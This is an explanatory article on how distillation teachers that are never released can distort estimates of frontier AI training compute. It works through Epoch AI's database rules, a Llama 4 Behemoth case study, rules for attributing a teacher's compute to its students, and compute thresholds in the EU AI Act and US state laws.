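# How unreleased teacher models can distort estimates of frontier training compute

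## Training compute, teachers and students

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to train an AI model. It has become a common measure of progress in AI because outsiders can estimate it, at least roughly, for models from many companies and years. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, reported in November 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) had grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

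Estimates of frontier training compute depend on publicly known models. But a company can train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and use it as a teacher for smaller models that it sells. The public record may then include only the smaller models, and if the missing teacher took more compute to train than any recorded model, the estimated trend is too low. Recorded values can also be too high, because developers publish few figures and outsiders estimate the rest.

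### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its own methods, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally.

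Unless otherwise stated, a model's training compute means the total compute used in the final training run that directly produced it. This excludes experiments and abandoned runs, which can use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI judges that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it consists mostly of large tables of adjustable numbers, its parameters. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* works out the cost of training from the matrix multiplications involved, but the result is easiest to see for one parameter and one token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the parameter multiplies one incoming number and the hardware adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP. The backward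 pass then works out how the model should change, given how wrong the prediction was. It needs two calculations per parameter: one finds how a change in that parameter would have altered the error, and the other hands the error signal back to the layer before. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP. For N parameters and D tokens the training compute C is

C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

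EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the same split and traces the rule to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind, which checked it by experiment.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those each token passes through, which may be a small fraction of the advertised size. The rule also leaves out the compute used to compare every token in a passage with every other. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this compute to the rest as the length of the passage divided by eight times the model's width. For a width of about 8,000, the two are equal at passages of about 64,000 tokens, so the omission is small for most pretraining.

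A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. A second model with ten times the active parameters and twice the tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times as much. If the larger model teaches the smaller and the developer releases only the smaller, a record of released models will include only the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

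### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training is everything that comes after. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

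In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating them takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Post-training was once a finishing step that used little compute, but by autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, its compute use was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. An estimate of training compute that omits post-training can therefore be much too low.

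It also weakens the link between a model's capability and the amount of pretraining behind it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on loss charts published by OpenAI and Anthropic, gives figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) interprets OpenAI's chart as showing that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training,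 with pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. A strong new model is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a huge pretraining run behind it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) compares the two forms of distillation.

The older form trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the training text begins "The capital of Australia is". An ordinary document supplies only one next word, while a teacher supplies a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.95 for Canberra and 0.03 for Sydney. The student learns to reproduce all these probabilities, so it also learns which wrong answers are more plausible, information that the text alone doesn't contain. The developer can compute and store the probabilities in advance, or run the teacher alongside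 the student.

In the other form, the teacher generates text, such as worked solutions or computer code, and the student trains on it like any other text. This doesn't require access to the teacher's internals, so it works with a competitor's product as well as a developer's own model. In both forms, the teacher has to process or produce many tokens. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) counts the compute for distillation as those forward passes plus the student's training, and leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

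A developer might spend heavily on a large model and then sell a small one mainly because the small one takes less computing to serve. Each token served to a customer takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so the larger of the two invented models above would need ten times as much arithmetic per token as the smaller, and would usually answer more slowly on the same hardware. Chips that are serving customers also can't be used for training, and Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went on running models for use. A developer may also want to prevent theft, since a rival cannot query a model that nobody outside the company can reach. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fake accounts to draw 16 million exchanges out of Claude, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. *Release tension*, an article from spring 2026, also makes the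 point about restricting access and adds a safety motive, describing how OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking abilities only to vetted users. These reasons make unreleased teachers plausible but don't show how many exist or how large they are.

### The largest run and the largest known run

Epoch AI's headline figure is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest *known* training run, that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The group looks for very large models among recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, so "known" mostly means "released". The omission ratio is the compute of the largest run that any developer had completed by a given date, divided by the compute of the largest known run at that date. A ratio of 1 means that no larger run is missing from the record, and a ratio of 3 means that the largest completed run used three times the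 compute of the largest known one.

An unreleased teacher raises this ratio only if it was trained with more compute than any model on record. A teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would not change the ratio as long as the record included Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It might still belong in a trend that follows the five largest models, as Epoch AI's does.

GPT-4.5 shows how a company's decision to release a model can affect estimates of frontier training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. GPT-5 followed in the summer and used less pretraining compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer. If OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 too expensive or too disappointing to sell and kept it as an internal tool, a record based on releases would have included only the smaller run.

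A training run can be left out of compute estimates in three ways. First, the developer may never disclose it. There can be no confirmed public examples of this, so anyone who suspects a case has to argue from indirect signs, such as the number of chips a company owns, the money it spends or the abilities of its smaller models.

A developer may also disclose a run late. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, on which 机器之心 identifies three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The August model's loss of 0.238 almost matched the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale in December. The November model reached 0.225, and Anthropic was already using it internally. 机器之心 describes it as the company's strongest internal model, not as a teacher. OpenAI's delay was shorter. Pachocki (2026) published that company's losses in *Perplexity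 and Intelligence* on 22 November, including one for an unreleased model from the same month. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's data and shows the internal model on the chart, but leaves it out of the fit. Late disclosure mostly distorts the most recent part of a trend, which is the part people extrapolate from.

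The third and most common possibility is that the developer discloses the model without its compute. Even the late disclosures just described gave losses and capability scores for the internal models, not FLOP totals. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is based on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it credited the model's unusually large jump in ability to human research but withheld the details. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* could only pass on speculation that the company had also scaled up training. Developers withhold compute totals for competitive reasons. Pachocki concedes that even publishing losses gives rivals a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

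These gaps can bias the recorded maximum in different ways. A training run unknown outside the developer can only make it too low, but a well-known model with undisclosed compute can make it too low or too high, because outsiders will estimate the figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. His statement does not cover unreleased models or every released one, so it does not establish the size of the largest run.

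### Who relies on the trend

Forecasters use estimates of frontier training compute to judge how long growth can continue. Epoch AI finds from its database that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. They could reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, after which compute might grow more slowly. An older Epoch AI study gave a low-end estimate of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest run the supply of training data would allow by 2030. Developers starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and increasing compute fivefold a year would reach that size in about three years, or in about a year and a half if the true starting point were ten times higher.

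Regulators use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If legislators believe that leading models are well above such a threshold when most are below it, the law will cover fewer models than its drafters intended. McCandlish makes this argument, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A hidden teacher raises the opposite worry, because an inspector who looked only at products could find them all below the threshold and miss the teacher above it. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that many proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, and that this becomes harder if frontier models need less compute than people thought.

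Researchers who measure algorithmic progress estimate how much less compute a given ability requires as methods improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses such gains as multipliers on compute and stresses that the multiplier can depend on the size of the run. His made-up example is a mixture-of-experts design that is worth 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. An error in the compute figure makes the estimated gain wrong too. Suppose a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP matches an older model that took 10²⁶. Methods then appear to have become ten times more efficient. If a fair share of the teacher's compute would add another 4 × 10²⁵, the gain is only twofold, and the rest of the apparent progress comes from uncounted compute. An outside estimate of compute that is too high hides real improvement in the methods.

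## How Epoch AI builds the compute record, and where a teacher drops out

Epoch AI's trend lines come from its database of AI models. A training run affects them only if the model has an entry, the entry has a figure for training compute, and Epoch AI uses that entry when it fits the trend. An unreleased teacher can drop out at any of these points.

### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI finds models in papers, press releases and news coverage. It runs an automated Google search for new releases each week, and its staff add other models by hand. According to *Inclusion*, the page that sets out Epoch AI's rules for entry, the most prominent releases are added within days, while others can take months.

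Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, describe one of these searches, which aimed to find every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. They looked up the best model on each benchmark with over 100 results in Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning research, and went through the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. They also checked Hugging Face, a repository of downloadable models, and read the first 100 search results for AI keywords in 15 languages other than English. They found 81 models above the threshold and another 86 that might be above it but had too little documentation for an estimate.

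All these methods start from public information. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that labs may build large models without announcing them, but don't know how many such models exist.

A model has to meet three criteria to get an entry. Its existence and its relevance to machine learning must be reliably documented. It must have a learned component, so a chess program made only of hand-written rules doesn't qualify. And somebody must have trained it, not just designed it.

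A model doesn't have to be released to be included in Epoch AI's database. *Records*, which defines the database's fields, lists "Unreleased" as one of the values for public access. DeepMind never offered its language model Gopher to the public, but Gopher has an entry because the company described it in a 2021 paper. An unreleased teacher is therefore missing from the database only if neither its developer nor anyone else has published enough about it.

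Companies often train several sizes of a model together. Epoch AI prefers to enter the version that used the most compute, and it adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. This should favour a teacher over its students, but if the developer keeps the teacher secret, Epoch AI enters the largest student instead.

Some of the trends use only notable models. A model is notable if it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, or similar historical significance. It also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train, in 2023 dollars, and at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far. Staff can also add models at their discretion. An unreleased teacher has no outside users and probably few citations, but a very large one would qualify on cost alone if Epoch AI knew enough to estimate it.

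The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 by November, when 1,429 of them (38%) had a figure for training compute. The rest can't appear in a compute trend, and they include some of the strongest models of their day. Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed the models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It had no compute figure for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it thought all four belonged on the list.

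### How Epoch AI estimates compute

If a developer reports a compute total, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise, Epoch AI prefers to count operations with the 6ND rule. If it lacks the figures for that, it multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak FLOP/s and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30% to 50%, but developers rarely publish it, and the database has a standard utilisation figure for only 63 models. If the hardware details are also missing, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores.

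Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, for Epoch AI to use both of the main methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The training also took 1.72 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the hardware method gives

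(1.72 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two results are within 10% of each other, and the database records 8.1 × 10²³.

Most entries also have a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one in either direction. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". The label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and describes whichever is least certain. An entry can be Confident even if Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation.

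Epoch AI gives its secondhand estimate for GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry. Taken literally, the label means that GPT-4's training compute, recorded as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The upper end is higher than the figure for Grok 4, which came out over two years later. The labels make more sense as rough grades than as exact intervals.

### Whether a teacher counts towards its student

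Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as its "total training compute, including pretraining, and including pretrained base models used as components". The total also includes fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose. Epoch AI also lists fine-tuning in its own column.

A base model is one that a developer trains further, so its parameters are the starting point for the new model. DeepSeek made its R1 model this way from V3. Epoch AI lists V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴, which is consistent with R1's figure including V3's. A distillation teacher supplies only outputs, and none of its parameters end up in the student, so it would be hard to call it a component. Still, the definition doesn't mention teachers, and neither do the field definitions or Epoch AI's overview of the documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025).

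In the entries for Meta's Llama 4 models, the students' figures leave out the compute used to train their teacher. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and announced their much larger teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch AI lists Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Scout at 4.1 × 10²⁴ and Maverick at 2.2 × 10²⁴. If the students' figures included Behemoth's training, both would be above 5.2 × 10²⁵, but Maverick's is about one twenty-fourth of that. In practice, then, a teacher's training compute can enter the record only if the teacher has its own entry.

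Epoch AI notes evidence about teachers when it has some. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't involve a larger or more expensive model.

It is less clear how Epoch AI treats the compute used to run a teacher to generate training data. DataHub, which hosts public datasets, has a copy of Epoch AI's files from March 2026, and its *API Access* lists the columns in each file. The frontier models file has one column for whether the developer used distillation or synthetic data and another for the compute used to generate that data. Both are separate from training compute, and neither is in Epoch AI's own guide to its fields. Even a complete figure in the second column would cover running the teacher but not training it.

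In an older case, the systems generated their own training data. DeepMind built AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play Go. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the training compute of each at more than 10²³ FLOP, and explained that most of it went on simulated games, which supplied the training data. A later Epoch AI table lists them at 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at least 150 times lower. Leaving out the simulated games might account for the drop, but this is a guess, since there is no mention of it in Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

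### Four teachers under these rules

If nobody outside the company knows about a teacher, Epoch AI has no documentation for it and gives it no entry. The student's entry looks ordinary and may be labelled Confident if the developer publishes the student's parameter count and training data size, because the label reflects only how well Epoch AI knows the student's own figures. Readers of the database would have no sign that a larger training run contributed to the student.

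A rumoured teacher might get an entry, depending on whether Epoch AI's staff judged the rumour "reliable", a term the documentation doesn't define. Epoch AI prefers papers and technical reports as sources but accepts news articles, and it warns that some Speculative figures may come from leaks. Accepting such sources for figures isn't quite a precedent for entering a rumoured model, because the secondhand figures for GPT-4 were about a model that OpenAI had announced and was selling, whereas a rumoured teacher may not exist.

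If the staff accepted the rumour, they would have to choose a date themselves, since there would be no announcement or release. They would presumably mark the teacher as unreleased and any compute figure as Speculative. Or they might leave the compute blank, as they do for most models, and then the entry couldn't affect a trend. Epoch AI's 2024 manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, had a further status, "Unverified", for entries the database manager hadn't yet reviewed. Epoch AI kept those out of its table of notable models.

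Llama 4 Behemoth is a teacher that its developer announced but never released. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, it was still in training when Meta released Scout and Maverick. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta already claimed that it outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. This was enough documentation for Epoch AI to enter the model as "Llama 4 Behemoth (preview)", with the same date as its students, 5 April 2025. Epoch AI based the compute figure on the parameter count and dataset size. It labelled the figure "High-precision" but noted that it was preliminary because training hadn't finished.

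Meta later abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly, according to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. If Meta stopped the run early, the recorded figure is too high. The rules can therefore lead to overcounting when a developer announces a run it doesn't complete.

When Meta announced Behemoth, only Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had larger compute figures in the table behind Epoch AI's trend since 2010. Without the announcement, the database would have lacked its third-largest run, and Behemoth's two students would have ranked far below the top ten.

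In the last case, the developer releases the teacher months after its students. The teacher then gets an entry, with a label that depends on how much the developer publishes about it. But Epoch AI dates models by their publication, announcement or release, and has no field for when training ended. A teacher that finished training in January and first became public in September would be missing from the record until September, and would then appear as a September model.

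The delay can also keep the teacher from counting as a frontier model, because Epoch AI ranks each model by compute as of its release date. In June 2024, a teacher trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By August 2025, at least five known models had been trained with more compute, so the same teacher released then would not have made the top five, which is now the cutoff for a frontier model.

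### Three ways to draw the trend

The broadest trend includes every notable model with a compute figure. Epoch AI fits a line to these figures on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Its headline result is that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The results table on the same page gives 4.7-fold, based on 428 models, the latest from September 2025. Epoch AI does not explain the difference there, though 4.4 is within the 90% interval.

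Another approach is to fit the line only to frontier models. Epoch AI defines these as models that ranked near the top for training compute when they came out. Its website still set the cutoff at the top ten in July 2026, but by November the cutoff was the top five, and 138 models qualified. The newest growth rate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is also based on the top five, but only among language models. The table compares these results with those of Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, whose data end in May of that year.

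| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| All notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× (headline 4.4×) | 4.3× to 5.2× |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Top ten at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Top five language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

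Leaving out one run barely changes a trend fitted to 428 models. But most of those models used far less compute than the largest models of their time, so the trend doesn't reliably show how much compute the largest runs used.

A frontier fit has fewer points, so each counts for more. A missing teacher also affects which other models qualify, because a later model that should have ranked sixth will rank fifth and enter a top-five fit. The exact cutoff seems to matter little. In the 2024 analysis, every cutoff from the top five to the top twenty gave growth of between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year. Epoch AI found similar stability across cutoffs of five, ten and fifteen for the period since 2018.

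The same analysis shows that just two models can substantially change the estimate of recent growth. Epoch AI ran the top-ten fit with and without the two AlphaGo systems, using the old, very high estimates of those systems' compute. A single line through the whole period from 2010 gave nearly the same growth rate either way, 5.26-fold a year with them and 5.30-fold without. But when Epoch AI allowed the growth rate to change partway through, the rate since about 2018 was 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without.

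The simplest approach is a running maximum, which plots the largest known run at each date. The writer Dror Poleg draws one from Epoch AI's data in *Frontier training compute* and warns that recent months may change as Epoch AI adds models. A missing run affects this method the most, because a single model sets the level until a larger one appears. Leaving out Behemoth would have made no difference, since Grok 3 was already larger. But if xAI had kept Grok 3 private, the maximum in the spring of 2025 would have been GPT-4.5's 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI prefers a group of top models partly because a trend based on record holders is more sensitive to outliers.

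In September 2026 Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's, so the highest compute estimate in its database had not risen for about fourteen months. If it had grown fivefold a year, it would have risen more than sixfold in that time. The database alone doesn't show whether developers had stopped training larger models or Epoch AI lacked the information to record them.

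## Which operations count towards a student's compute

Epoch AI's database excludes the compute used to train a teacher from the student's figure. Whether that is an undercount depends on what the figure is meant to measure. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated data for it, but it has not settled the question.

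The question arose because GPT-5 seemed to have cost so little to train. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model trained with newer post-training methods could match GPT-4.5's performance with about $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million, and $2 million of post-training in either case. These amounts cover only the final training run. If a larger model had written some of the smaller model's training data, part of the apparent tenfold saving would be compute used by the larger model, which these amounts leave out. Epoch AI has no evidence that this happened with GPT-5, and it doesn't answer the question it raised.

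### The full cost of a distilled model

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the cost of distillation into three parts: training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. With the usual rules of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass and 6 FLOP for training, the total is

C ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

Here Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of active parameters in the student and the teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens each was trained on. The middle term has a 2 because the teacher only makes a forward pass over the student's tokens and is not trained on them. The researchers use a slightly more exact count because comparing tokens with one another takes up a noticeable share of the compute in the small models they studied.

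Running a large teacher can take more compute than training the student. The ratio of the middle term to the first is Nₜ/(3Nₛ), so running the teacher takes more compute whenever it has more than three times the student's active parameters.

Busbridge and colleagues multiply each of the teacher's terms by a factor between 0 and 1, depending on how much of it should count towards the student's compute. The training term drops out if the teacher already exists, or if the developer wants it anyway, for instance to serve customers. The forward-pass term drops out if the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for so many students that each student's share is negligible. Both terms count in full if the developer trains a teacher and uses it for only one student.

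These rules are sensible for planning a budget, because a company deciding whether to make another student should ignore what it has already spent on the teacher. But someone estimating how much compute the company used can't leave out the operations that money paid for, because the chips still performed them.

The formula describes distillation from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher generates text instead, the middle term should use the number of tokens it generated in place of Dₛ. That number could be much smaller than Dₛ if synthetic text is a minor part of the student's training data, or much larger if the developer discards most of the text. If the teacher generates 100 solutions to each problem and the developer keeps the best 10, the teacher uses ten times the compute one would estimate from the final dataset.

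The same researchers also found that, when they counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best student they could make with a given total was always worse than a model of the same size trained directly with that total. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. The researchers tested models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and measured only how well each model predicted text, so the result may not carry over exactly to frontier models after post-training.

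### Llama 4 as an example

Meta published enough about Llama 4 for outsiders to calculate all three terms. *The Llama 4 Herd* gives the teacher, Behemoth, 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion. Lockwood lists 17 billion active parameters for Maverick and Scout and puts Behemoth's training data at over 30 trillion tokens. The students' token counts, 22 trillion for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout, come from *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI. For Maverick the terms are:

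Student training: 6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Teacher forward passes: 2 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Teacher training: 6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times the compute of Maverick's own training. The first and last terms match Epoch AI's entries for Maverick and Behemoth, which suggests that Epoch AI did the same multiplication. The middle term isn't in either entry.

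It is probably too high, though, because Meta "codistilled" Maverick, training the student alongside the teacher. A model makes a forward pass over every token as part of its own training. If Behemoth and Maverick trained on the same text, Maverick could learn from the probabilities Behemoth was producing anyway, and Meta would have needed extra forward passes only for text that Behemoth hadn't trained on. So the true middle term is between zero and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

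The last term may be too high as well, since whatever Meta spent on training Behemoth after releasing the students can't have helped them.

The formula entirely omits the compute used for data filtering and reinforcement learning. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Meta had unnamed Llama models judge which training examples were easiest to predict, then removed the easiest half. Judging an example takes a forward pass whether or not the developer keeps it.

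Epoch AI gives two slightly inconsistent figures for Behemoth's training compute. Its entry for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.5 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ it records for GPT-4, but a note in its GPT-5 article says more than three times, which would be over 6.3 × 10²⁵. Behemoth would have needed about 36 trillion training tokens to reach the higher figure, which "over 30 trillion" doesn't rule out. Adding the forward passes for Maverick would also bring the total to about 6.5 × 10²⁵, but there is no sign that Epoch AI did this. The note was probably just a loose comparison, and the GPT-4 figure is so uncertain that the difference between 2.5 and 3 means little.

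### Sharing a teacher among its students

If Behemoth taught both Maverick and Scout, as *The Llama 4 Herd* indicates, counting all of Behemoth's training towards each student counts the same 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP twice. The table compares this rule with three others. Its forward-pass figures are maximums, calculated as if Meta had run Behemoth separately over every token of each student's training data.

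| Rule | Maverick | Scout | Both students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training only | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Marginal cost (adds the teacher's forward passes) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Equal shares (also adds half the teacher's training) | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Full attribution (also adds all the teacher's training) | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

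On these assumptions, Meta used 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the three models. Full attribution gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ for the two students alone. If Behemoth also has its own entry, as it does in Epoch AI's database, the three figures add up to 2.0 × 10²⁶. This is more than twice the real total because it includes Behemoth's training three times.

Counting all of a teacher's compute towards its student also has no clear stopping point. Behemoth may have learned from text written by an earlier Llama model, which may have had a teacher of its own. Applied consistently, the rule would count much of the compute a developer had ever used towards each new model.

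Splitting the teacher's compute equally among its students avoids double counting, as long as the teacher has no entry of its own. But each student's figure then depends on how many students there are. If Meta had used Behemoth to teach a third model a year later, Maverick's figure would have fallen from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with no change to Maverick. Outsiders rarely know how many students a teacher has, and they can't know for a secret teacher. Dividing the compute in proportion to the number of tokens each student saw would give Maverick a fairer figure but would need still more information.

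The marginal rule counts only the compute used to train the student and to run the teacher for it. If the teacher has a separate entry, all the compute is counted exactly once: 4.2 × 10²⁵ for the students plus 5.2 × 10²⁵ for Behemoth makes 9.4 × 10²⁵. This seems to be the best rule for a public database, since nobody has to revise old entries when a new student appears. But it relies on the teacher having an entry. If Meta had kept Behemoth secret, the largest part of the compute would be missing from the record.

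For Maverick and Scout, Epoch AI follows the narrowest rule in the table, the student's own training only.

### A missing run and an understated student

People who suspect that hidden teachers distort the compute trend may be making either of two independent claims. One is that the largest training run is missing from the record, and the other is that a student's recorded compute is too low to explain what it can do.

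In Meta's case, only the claim about students could be true. Epoch AI's database includes Behemoth, so no run is missing, but Maverick's figure is about a thirtieth of the total compute when its teacher's training is included. If a company had secretly trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, been disappointed by it and never used it as a teacher, every released model's figure would be correct. The omission ratio would still be 2, because the largest known run, Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

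The two errors also need different corrections. If the largest run is missing, the remedy is to add the teacher as a separate model, with its own compute and the date its training ended. Adding its compute to the students would make the trend less accurate. Behemoth ranked third in Epoch AI's table when Meta announced it. If all of Behemoth's compute had been counted towards each student, Scout and Maverick would have ranked third and fourth, and Behemoth fifth. A trend based on the five largest models would then have counted Behemoth's training run three times, twice as part of a larger total.

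Teacher-inclusive compute is more useful for measuring algorithmic progress, but counting all of the teacher's compute overstates how much the student's ability required. Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer whose compute budget had to cover the teacher would do better to train the student directly. If distillation helped Maverick at all, and if the finding holds for models of that size, training an equally good model directly would have taken more than 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no more than 6.7 × 10²⁵. An estimate of algorithmic progress should be given as a range that reflects this uncertainty.

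The researchers' calculations also suggest that Meta didn't build Behemoth just to teach Maverick. For students with more than about 10 billion parameters and total compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, they found it best to divide the compute equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Training the student would then take a third of the total, but training Maverick took about 3%, while training Behemoth took 78%. These proportions make more sense if Meta planned to release Behemoth too, or to use it for many students. In either case, counting all of Behemoth's training compute towards Maverick would be hard to justify.

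### What the laws count

Lawmakers who base rules on compute have to make the same choice, and Europe has made it differently from California and New York.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. When calculating this total, developers should, as a general rule, "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to ...", according to an annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

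The guidelines count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even if the developer discarded some of that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers need not count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. The guidelines are therefore close to the marginal rule.

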